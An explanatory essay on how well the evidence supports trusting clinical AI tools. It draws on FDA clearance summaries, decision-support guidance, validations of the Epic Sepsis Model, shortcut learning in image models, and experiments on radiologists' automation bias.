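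A maker may have run a clinical study that the summary does not mention, so Windecker and colleagues counted missing information separately from an explicit report of no study. Of their 903 devices, 505 had a clinical performance study, 218 (24%) explicitly had none, and 180 had summaries with no information either way. A narrower audit, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, found that a similar share, 22.8%, had no clinical testing.

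Even the 505 reported studies were mostly of limited use for deciding whether to defer. Their summaries described 193 as retrospective, meaning researchers ran the tool on scans or records collected earlier. Another 41 were prospective without randomisation, 12 were randomised, and 259 had no stated design. A retrospective study can measure accuracy well if researchers choose the cases carefully, but the stored cases may be easier or clearer than the ones a busy hospital sees. It also cannot show what doctors will do with the tool's answers.

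Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked beyond the summaries for trials. They combined the FDA's list with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology, covering devices authorised up to 5 December 2025. One program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name plus words such as "mortality" or "readmission". Another collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and the researchers checked those trials by hand and looked for publications.

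Thirty-four devices, or 2.5%, were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was a measure of process, such as how quickly staff worked. Only three trials had a main outcome that patients experience directly, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology had three registered trials for its 1,059 devices.

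The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes" is stronger than this method can support, because three is only the number the search found. The search started from the FDA's summary pages, so it could easily have missed trials that a university or hospital registered after the device went on sale. It may also have favoured company-run trials, which would help explain why industry sponsored 32 of the 34. Four of the 34 were retrospective, although the paper describes them all as prospective. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed trials, and that without a comparison group of ordinary devices they can't tell whether the problem is specific to AI. Still, even if the search found only a tenth of the trials, testing on patient outcomes would be rare.

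### What a missing study can prove

The FDA warns that its summaries "do not include most of the information" that a manufacturer may submit. When a summary omits the sample size, critics therefore cannot conclude that nobody tested the device or that the FDA's reviewers never saw the results.

The 218 devices explicitly reported as having no clinical study are better evidence, but they do not all deserve the same suspicion. About a quarter of the devices Windecker and colleagues examined combine software with physical equipment, and the lists include whole scanners in which AI is one of many components. A maker can check some things without patients, such as whether new software measures a standard test object correctly, but checks like these are not enough for a tool that doctors use to diagnose cancer.

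If only the maker and the FDA can see a study, a hospital can't use it to judge whether the tool suits its patients. The hospital could ask the maker for the data or run its own test. If it does neither, its doctors are relying on the FDA's general judgement that the device is acceptable, even though the FDA didn't judge whether it suits that hospital's patients.

Schmidt and Blatt thought most users would need an independent certifier to vouch for a tool. The FDA does part of that job. Its reviewers consider whether a maker's studies suit the device's intended use, and clearance is some evidence that the device does roughly what its maker says. But for most AI devices, the public cannot see enough to know how well the device works.

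### A stronger file

In April 2018, the FDA authorised the autonomous retinal reader from Sánchez's review, then called IDx-DR, through the De Novo route, which is for devices with no predicate. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the system identifies patients who need to see an eye specialist but does not give a final diagnosis. The manufacturer accepts liability for it under contract, which is unusual.

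No doctor would be there to catch mistakes, so the system's accuracy alone mattered a great deal. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes a test of it in primary care clinics, on people with no history of the eye disease. The clinics' operators followed a standardised training protocol before they started. Certified photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded. This gave the researchers a better reference standard than the system's own pictures could have.

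The researchers set targets in advance for sensitivity (above 85%) and specificity (above 82.5%). The system exceeded both, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target. The researchers also reported that the system obtained a usable image for 96.1% of participants, so a clinic would need a plan for the other 4%.

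In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild disease. At that rate, about three in four of the system's positive results would be correct. In a clinic where the rate was only 10%, about half would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. That many false positives is tolerable when the next step is an appointment with a specialist who can look again, but would be much less tolerable if the next step were surgery.

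This file supports deferring to the algorithm for patients like those in the trial, in clinics with similar cameras and trained operators. It provides far better evidence of accuracy on the actual task than most 510(k) files seem to. But the trial didn't measure whether fewer people lost their sight. Someone still had to show that patients with a positive result saw a specialist and were treated in time.

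A predicate backed by strong evidence may also raise expectations for later devices. The maker of EyeArt, a similar system that the FDA cleared in 2020, ran its own pivotal trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients, though some of the researchers worked for the system's maker. So a chain of predicates can pass on good testing practices as well as gaps in evidence, depending on what the FDA asked of the first device.

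### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A trial tests one version of a program, but makers often want to improve it afterwards. Until recently, a maker might have needed a new submission each time it retrained its model. The FDA now lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan lists the intended changes and explains how the maker will develop and test each one and assess its effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

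For example, the maker of a retinal reader might plan to support a new camera. The plan could require a test on several hundred new patients and forbid release if sensitivity fell below 85%. A good plan of this kind would keep the tool's record applicable to the version a doctor is using, while a vague one would allow the maker to cite an old version's record in support of a new version that nobody had tested properly.

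The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices in one industry count of 2025 clearances had such a plan. But the plans cover only changes the maker intends, so they would not detect a loss of accuracy caused by a hospital's new scanners or sicker patients.

### Software a doctor can supposedly check

Some clinical software never goes through any of these routes. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out the four conditions that such software must meet:

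- It does not analyse medical images, signals such as a heart tracing, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or the text of a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

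The last condition is a legal test of whether a doctor can check the advice. This is sensible because advice that a doctor can easily check needs less outside testing than advice she has to take on trust. But together the conditions classify some software oddly. Software that marks spots on a mammogram is always a device because it analyses an image, while a program that recommends a drug in prose may be exempt, although its advice is usually harder to check.

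For software to pass the review test, the FDA recommends that its maker tell users what information it needs, how its developers built and validated it, what data they used and how it performed in studies. The output should also identify anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. Much of this information resembles the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning proposed. It could give a doctor good reasons to trust a tool in general while leaving her unable to tell whether it is right about a particular patient. She would then still be deferring to the tool, which the review test is supposed to make unnecessary.

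The FDA's examples are stricter than these recommendations. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's details match them, so a doctor could repeat the reasoning. A program that suggests what to do after a mammogram report fails, even though its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The doctor can't see which information it took from the record, whether its developers tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced its suggestion. The maker of a neural network could easily supply the first two, but would probably have to account for the influence of the variables with an explanation added afterwards, which would have the problems that Rudin and Babic describe.

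The condition is hardest to apply to language models. At a public briefing in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the moderator asked how it applies to them. Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, answered that such software may pass "if it can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its advice independently, which more or less restates the condition. A model that links every claim to a guideline might satisfy it, provided that the links support the claims and doctors have time to follow them. Asked what usability evidence would show that doctors can do this, Deoras said the FDA had no specific recommendations. Makers may ask the agency for a ruling on their software, but the officials presented this as optional, so the exemption could rest on a company's own opinion that users can check the software's advice.

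### The January 2026 guidance

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Formally it still does, because it fails the third condition. But in the version revised in January 2026, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

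The same policy covers many risk scores. A program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA will still treat it as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, because the doctor would not have time to consider the basis of the prediction. The FDA applies the same reasoning to software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm, which fairly describes the Epic Sepsis Model. Deoras added that a short forecast doesn't automatically fail and that intensive care patients are not a special category, because the criterion is how quickly the professional must act.

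Urgency used to count under both the third and fourth conditions, but now counts only under the fourth. The FDA links urgency to automation bias, which it says increases in emergencies because people have too little time to consider other information. It defines automation bias broadly, so that following any incorrect advice is an error of commission.

Lack of time is only one reason a doctor may not check advice. She has weeks to think about a ten-year fracture forecast, but after those weeks she still has nothing to compare it with. The guidance is thus less strict about long-range forecasts, which are among the hardest to verify, than about urgent alerts that a blood test may settle within a day or two. There is a reasonable case for this, since an urgent mistake can kill someone before anybody notices it. But it means the FDA's test is a better measure of whether a doctor has the chance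 to review a recommendation than of whether she can find out if it is true.

Supporters of the revision mostly objected to the old rule about lists. The law firm Frier Levitt reports the complaint that it forced developers to offer an artificial choice where guidelines pointed to a single best treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that others, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. On the other side, *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a post on the personal blog Docnotes, argues that the revision "meaningfully expands the space" for sophisticated software to operate without oversight, that the quality of explanations will vary, and that automation bias remains a real risk.

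Adding two poor options to a list would not make a doctor think harder if she always chose the first. But a single answer hides any alternatives, and the new policy depends on someone having correctly decided that there were none. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". If a program wrongly rules out a second diagnosis, it will present the case as having only one reasonable answer, and the doctor will have less reason to question that answer than if she had seen a list.

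Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* finds the change on single recommendations significant but "a bit confusing". JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* sees a significant shift and notes that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The policy on single recommendations states how the FDA intends to use its discretion, so the agency could reverse it without changing the law.

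A doctor may therefore see two programs on the same screen, one that went through FDA review and another that reached her without it because its maker concluded that she could check it. The second program is not necessarily less accurate, but she cannot assume that a regulator has looked at it.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should remain aware of. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

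Medical AI generally counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if European device law already requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to it yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

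Article 14 may well improve how makers describe a system's limits, and it gives hospitals a reason to decide who is responsible for monitoring the system. But it cannot make the system's advice verifiable, and a doctor who cannot tell when to override that advice gains little from having the power to do so.

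## Re-testing tools on new patients

A hospital that wants more than a regulator's approval can look for evidence from patients like its own, or collect some. External validation tests a finished tool on patients from a place or time not covered by the data used to build it. Researchers can do this without seeing inside the tool, so it is well suited to opaque algorithms.

Developers usually test their own models first. They set aside some patients' records, fit the model to the rest, and measure how well it does on the records they set aside. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a local habit, such as when doctors order blood tests, because the records set aside come from the same hospitals as the rest.

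In an external validation, researchers test an unchanged model on every eligible patient at a new hospital over some period. They compare the model's scores with a reference standard that establishes who had the disease. If the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes, they must also decide which of a patient's scores to count, and up to what time. These decisions have greatly affected the results for the Epic Sepsis Model, which is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care.

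### Version 1 in Michigan

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, after developing and validating it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it. That year, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* summarises the study, which examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in about 7% of them.

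The model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents and earlier reports had given 0.76 to 0.83. Some coverage misread the 0.63 as meaning that the model was right 63% of the time. Michigan's alert went off at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%.

For 1,000 patients, 7% of them with sepsis, those rates give roughly these numbers:

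| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would not set off an alert. A doctor would learn very little from the absence of an alert, because it would lower a patient's estimated chance of sepsis only from 7% to about 6%.

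Many of the correct alerts were also for patients whom doctors were already treating. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. They made up 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, not 7% of the cases that clinicians missed, as news reports said. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so about one in 38 of its flags was for such a patient.

Frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient whose lung disease left him breathless with a racing heart. The record system flagged possible sepsis two or three times a day, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they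 were failing the patient.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that Michigan had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have caught even fewer than the third of cases it did catch, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is a fair point in the model's favour, provided that a hospital has enough staff to examine all the other patients it flags.

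The company also denied that the model was secret, because administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs. That access could help a hospital's data scientists, but probably not a nurse responding to an alert.

The disagreement about how to define sepsis mattered more. No single test can diagnose it, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to medical records, usually looking for signs of infection together with failing organs. The Michigan researchers used rules close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while Epic had used billing codes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), a spokesperson says that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition", and that the current international consensus, called Sepsis-3, did not exist when Epic developed its first model.

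Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. He also told people on Twitter to avoid "dunking" on the company, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). But he thought Epic's models deserved extra scrutiny because the company also controls the platform on which hospitals run other developers' models.

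The definition of sepsis makes a large difference. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. There were 5,832 cases under one definition, 3,881 under another and only 2,366 under the third. The paper also cites a study elsewhere in which version 1 had an AUC of 0.83, with diagnosis codes as the reference standard.

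Billing codes are a particularly poor training label for an early warning system. Andrew Wong, the Michigan study's first author, told MedCity News that Epic had in effect trained the model to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis". An alert is meant above all to help patients whose sepsis nobody has recognised, but the hospital may never bill those patients for sepsis, and the model then learns from their records as though they did not have it.

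### When the score copies the doctor

Epic's developers also defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

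Version 1 of the model made this worse by using antibiotic orders as predictors. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:15, the software recalculates the score with the new order and raises an alert. At 3:00, a lab result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher comparing the alert with the criteria would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the alert.

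Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs. Removing antibiotics from those inputs would not necessarily stop it. Doctors often order blood cultures or a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so the order itself is informative whatever the result.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on scores from after doctors had acted. For each of 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, they looked for orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers then tested the model three times, stopping the clock earlier each time:

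| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is slightly worse than guessing. The University of Michigan's own news story, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests that the software "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

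Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. It did not use doctors' orders, but its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Hospitals know less about patients early in their stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. The method may also have slightly understated performance, because it used each patient's highest score, and a shorter record gives the score fewer chances to rise. Whatever the cause, version 1 gave Michigan's doctors little help in finding sepsis they did not already suspect.

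Tests elsewhere were also discouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model's sensitivity for sepsis within six hours of an alert was 14.7%, and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning was zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

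### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company trained this version on Sepsis-3 cases and let each hospital system retrain it on local patients. The inputs still include the medicines that staff give, so researchers needed to check again for leakage.

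*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, did so in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To make the sites comparable, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
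|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 improved on version 1, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% when run silently on the same patients. Version 2 remained nearly as accurate when the researchers ignored every score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so most of its accuracy does not come from doctors' recent orders.

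The thresholds show why a hospital shouldn't borrow another hospital's settings without testing them. With the thresholds in the table, a score of 20 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody could tell how many fewer without testing it there. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 paper by Ben Van Calster and colleagues, makes the general point that a validation shows only how a tool did in one place over one period.

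The study probably makes version 2 look better than it would on a ward, partly because of which patients were excluded. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

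The model was also in live use, so its alerts could affect the reference standard. The Sepsis-3 rules define a suspected infection partly by an order for cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, who would then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted. The researchers argue that this effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch and all four systems had already been using version 1 for alerts.

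The Mass General Brigham study avoided this problem by running version 2 without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the rules for Medicare's quality reporting and 0.85 under the rules for public health surveillance. The Sepsis-3 figure held up when the researchers counted only scores from before an order for antibiotics or cultures, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. That drop is hard to reconcile with their report of no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. The lactate analysis may have covered sicker patients, though, since a measure of precision rose as the AUC fell.

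In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Michigan had turned off version 1's alerts for a time early in the pandemic, but it was running them again when it switched in late 2024, three years after its researchers had published their results. Even after a damaging validation, a tool stays in use until someone at each hospital reads the study, decides that it applies there, and arranges a replacement.

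Many US hospitals use predictive models without checking how accurate they are on their own patients. In a national survey that Paige Nong and colleagues published in 2025, 61% of hospitals that used such models had evaluated their accuracy on local data.

### Why a high AUC can coexist with mostly false alarms

MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four systems, 0.92, yet four out of five of its alerts would be false at the 60% threshold. Both can be true because the AUC is based on comparing one patient who has sepsis with one who does not, while a hospital has far more patients without sepsis than with it.

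Of every 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, about 18 involved sepsis and 982 did not. The model would flag 11 of the 18. Its specificity was 96%, so it would also flag 4% of the 982, or 39 encounters, and only 11 of its 50 alerts would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about 1% of encounters without sepsis. Oregon had a lower AUC than MetroHealth but a higher positive predictive value, mainly because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

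An AUC can also be high because many of the patients are easy to rank. In 68% of the visits in the Mass General Brigham study, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, so a model can raise its AUC a lot by giving them low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor on a hospital ward.

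Another problem is that most validations give each patient one score, usually the highest, while staff see alerts throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, where version 2 was running silently. For patients with sepsis, the usual method took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For everyone else it took the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%.

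When Tuttle and colleagues instead assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it goes off, a common remedy for alert fatigue. The AUC fell further, to 0.53, apparently because an early false alert could suppress a later, correct one.

Tufts used the standard version without local retraining, which may partly explain its poor result. At the four systems that had retrained the model, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86 when researchers scored each prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours. But false alarms were still a problem, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts over a 12-hour period to catch one case.

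These false positives, like the retinal reader's, are easier to tolerate if they lead only to a quick check by a nurse than if they lead to antibiotics.

### Image models that recognised the hospital

Re-testing exposed a different failure in software that reads images. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

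The researchers found that a network could identify which of the two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Knowing the institution helped predict pneumonia because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed it, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. Predicting pneumonia from the institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.86.

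Researchers call this shortcut learning. Training rewards any feature that separates ill patients from healthy ones in the data, whether or not it is related to the disease. Here, pooling data from several hospitals created the shortcut because their pneumonia rates were so different, even though pooling is supposed to make a model more general.

The scanner used can also predict the diagnosis. In 2019, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues reported that a network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. A network could also identify the scanner model from the same X-rays almost perfectly. When the researchers tested the fracture network on patients matched so that facts such as age, scanner and the urgency of the order no longer predicted who had a fracture, its AUC fell to 0.52. They needed only a test set in which the shortcut no longer worked, not patients from another hospital.

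These results are old, and they don't show that current image readers have the same fault. But the problem recurred in 2020, when many researchers trained networks to detect Covid-19 using X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 of the more carefully documented Covid-19 imaging models and judged that none was fit for clinical use. Journals have since adopted stricter reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD+AI, which both of the large 2026 studies of the sepsis model followed. Better reporting makes a shortcut easier for others to spot, but someone still has to run the test that would reveal it.

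### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

A tool can also accurately predict the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, audits a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer extra help to people with complex illnesses. The audit used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital.

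The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically enrolled patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Their scores therefore made them appear healthier than they were, even though race was not an input.

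If the developer had repeated its own test at another hospital, the score would probably have passed, because it predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with measures of health. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. When the researchers worked with the company to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring organisations that receive its funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the decision tools they use.

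### Accurate predictions and better care

Even a good validation does not show whether using the tool changes what doctors do or helps patients recover. An alert helps only if someone notices it, goes to the patient and does something useful that they would not have done anyway. The benefit also has to outweigh the harm from treating or worrying about people who were never septic. The 2026 study of four health systems did not measure the effect on deaths, and its researchers call for studies that do.

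A model can score well for predicting an event and still warn doctors too late to change anything. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, version 2's median warning came only 1.9 hours before that point. The survey may exaggerate the problem, since every patient in it had sepsis, and a doctor on a ward has to pick such patients out from many others.

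A tool that does poorly in validation may still be useful. Its alerts may prompt staff to look again at patients they would otherwise have left until later. MetroHealth ran a randomised trial of version 1's alerts in its emergency department and found that patients received antibiotics sooner with them.

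## Experiments on how clinicians use AI advice

Knowing how often a tool is right isn't enough to predict how often doctors using it will be right, because they may accept its mistakes or overrule it when it is correct. Researchers study this mostly in laboratories, where they can safely choose which advice will be wrong. They give clinicians cases with known answers, show them advice, and compare their accuracy after good and bad advice. However, participants may take less care than they would at work because no patient is at risk.

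### Wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The rating largely determines what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system and controlled which suggestions were right. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

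| Radiologists | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but they still did far worse when the system's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

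The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and 30% is a high error rate for the suggestions. All 27 radiologists had suggestions throughout, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same mammograms unaided, and some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult. A rating one category off also counted as wrong, though it would not always change a patient's care. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions influence experts, but accuracy probably wouldn't drop by the same amount in a clinic.

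Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on brain scans from 20 patients, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had so few readers that one expert who was unusually unwilling to follow the AI could have made a large difference.

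Wrong advice did much less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's decision and a heat map. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the mammography experiment, because they measure how people changed their own answers, while that experiment compared two sets of cases. But it is also plausible that people are harder to sway once they have committed to an answer. If so, a hospital could cheaply get some protection from wrong advice by hiding the software's answer until the doctor has recorded hers.

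### Cancers the software did not mark

A reader can also be misled when the AI leaves an area unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises a pilot study of this, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues. Ten mammography readers first worked unaided. Six weeks later they used a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. Cameras tracked where the readers looked.

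The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers without the tool but 39% with it.

The readers looked slightly less closely at the missed cancers when they had the tool. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to account for a fall of 32 points. Perhaps the readers often looked at the cancer, noticed that the tool hadn't marked it, and decided it was harmless. If so, telling them to look harder wouldn't help much.

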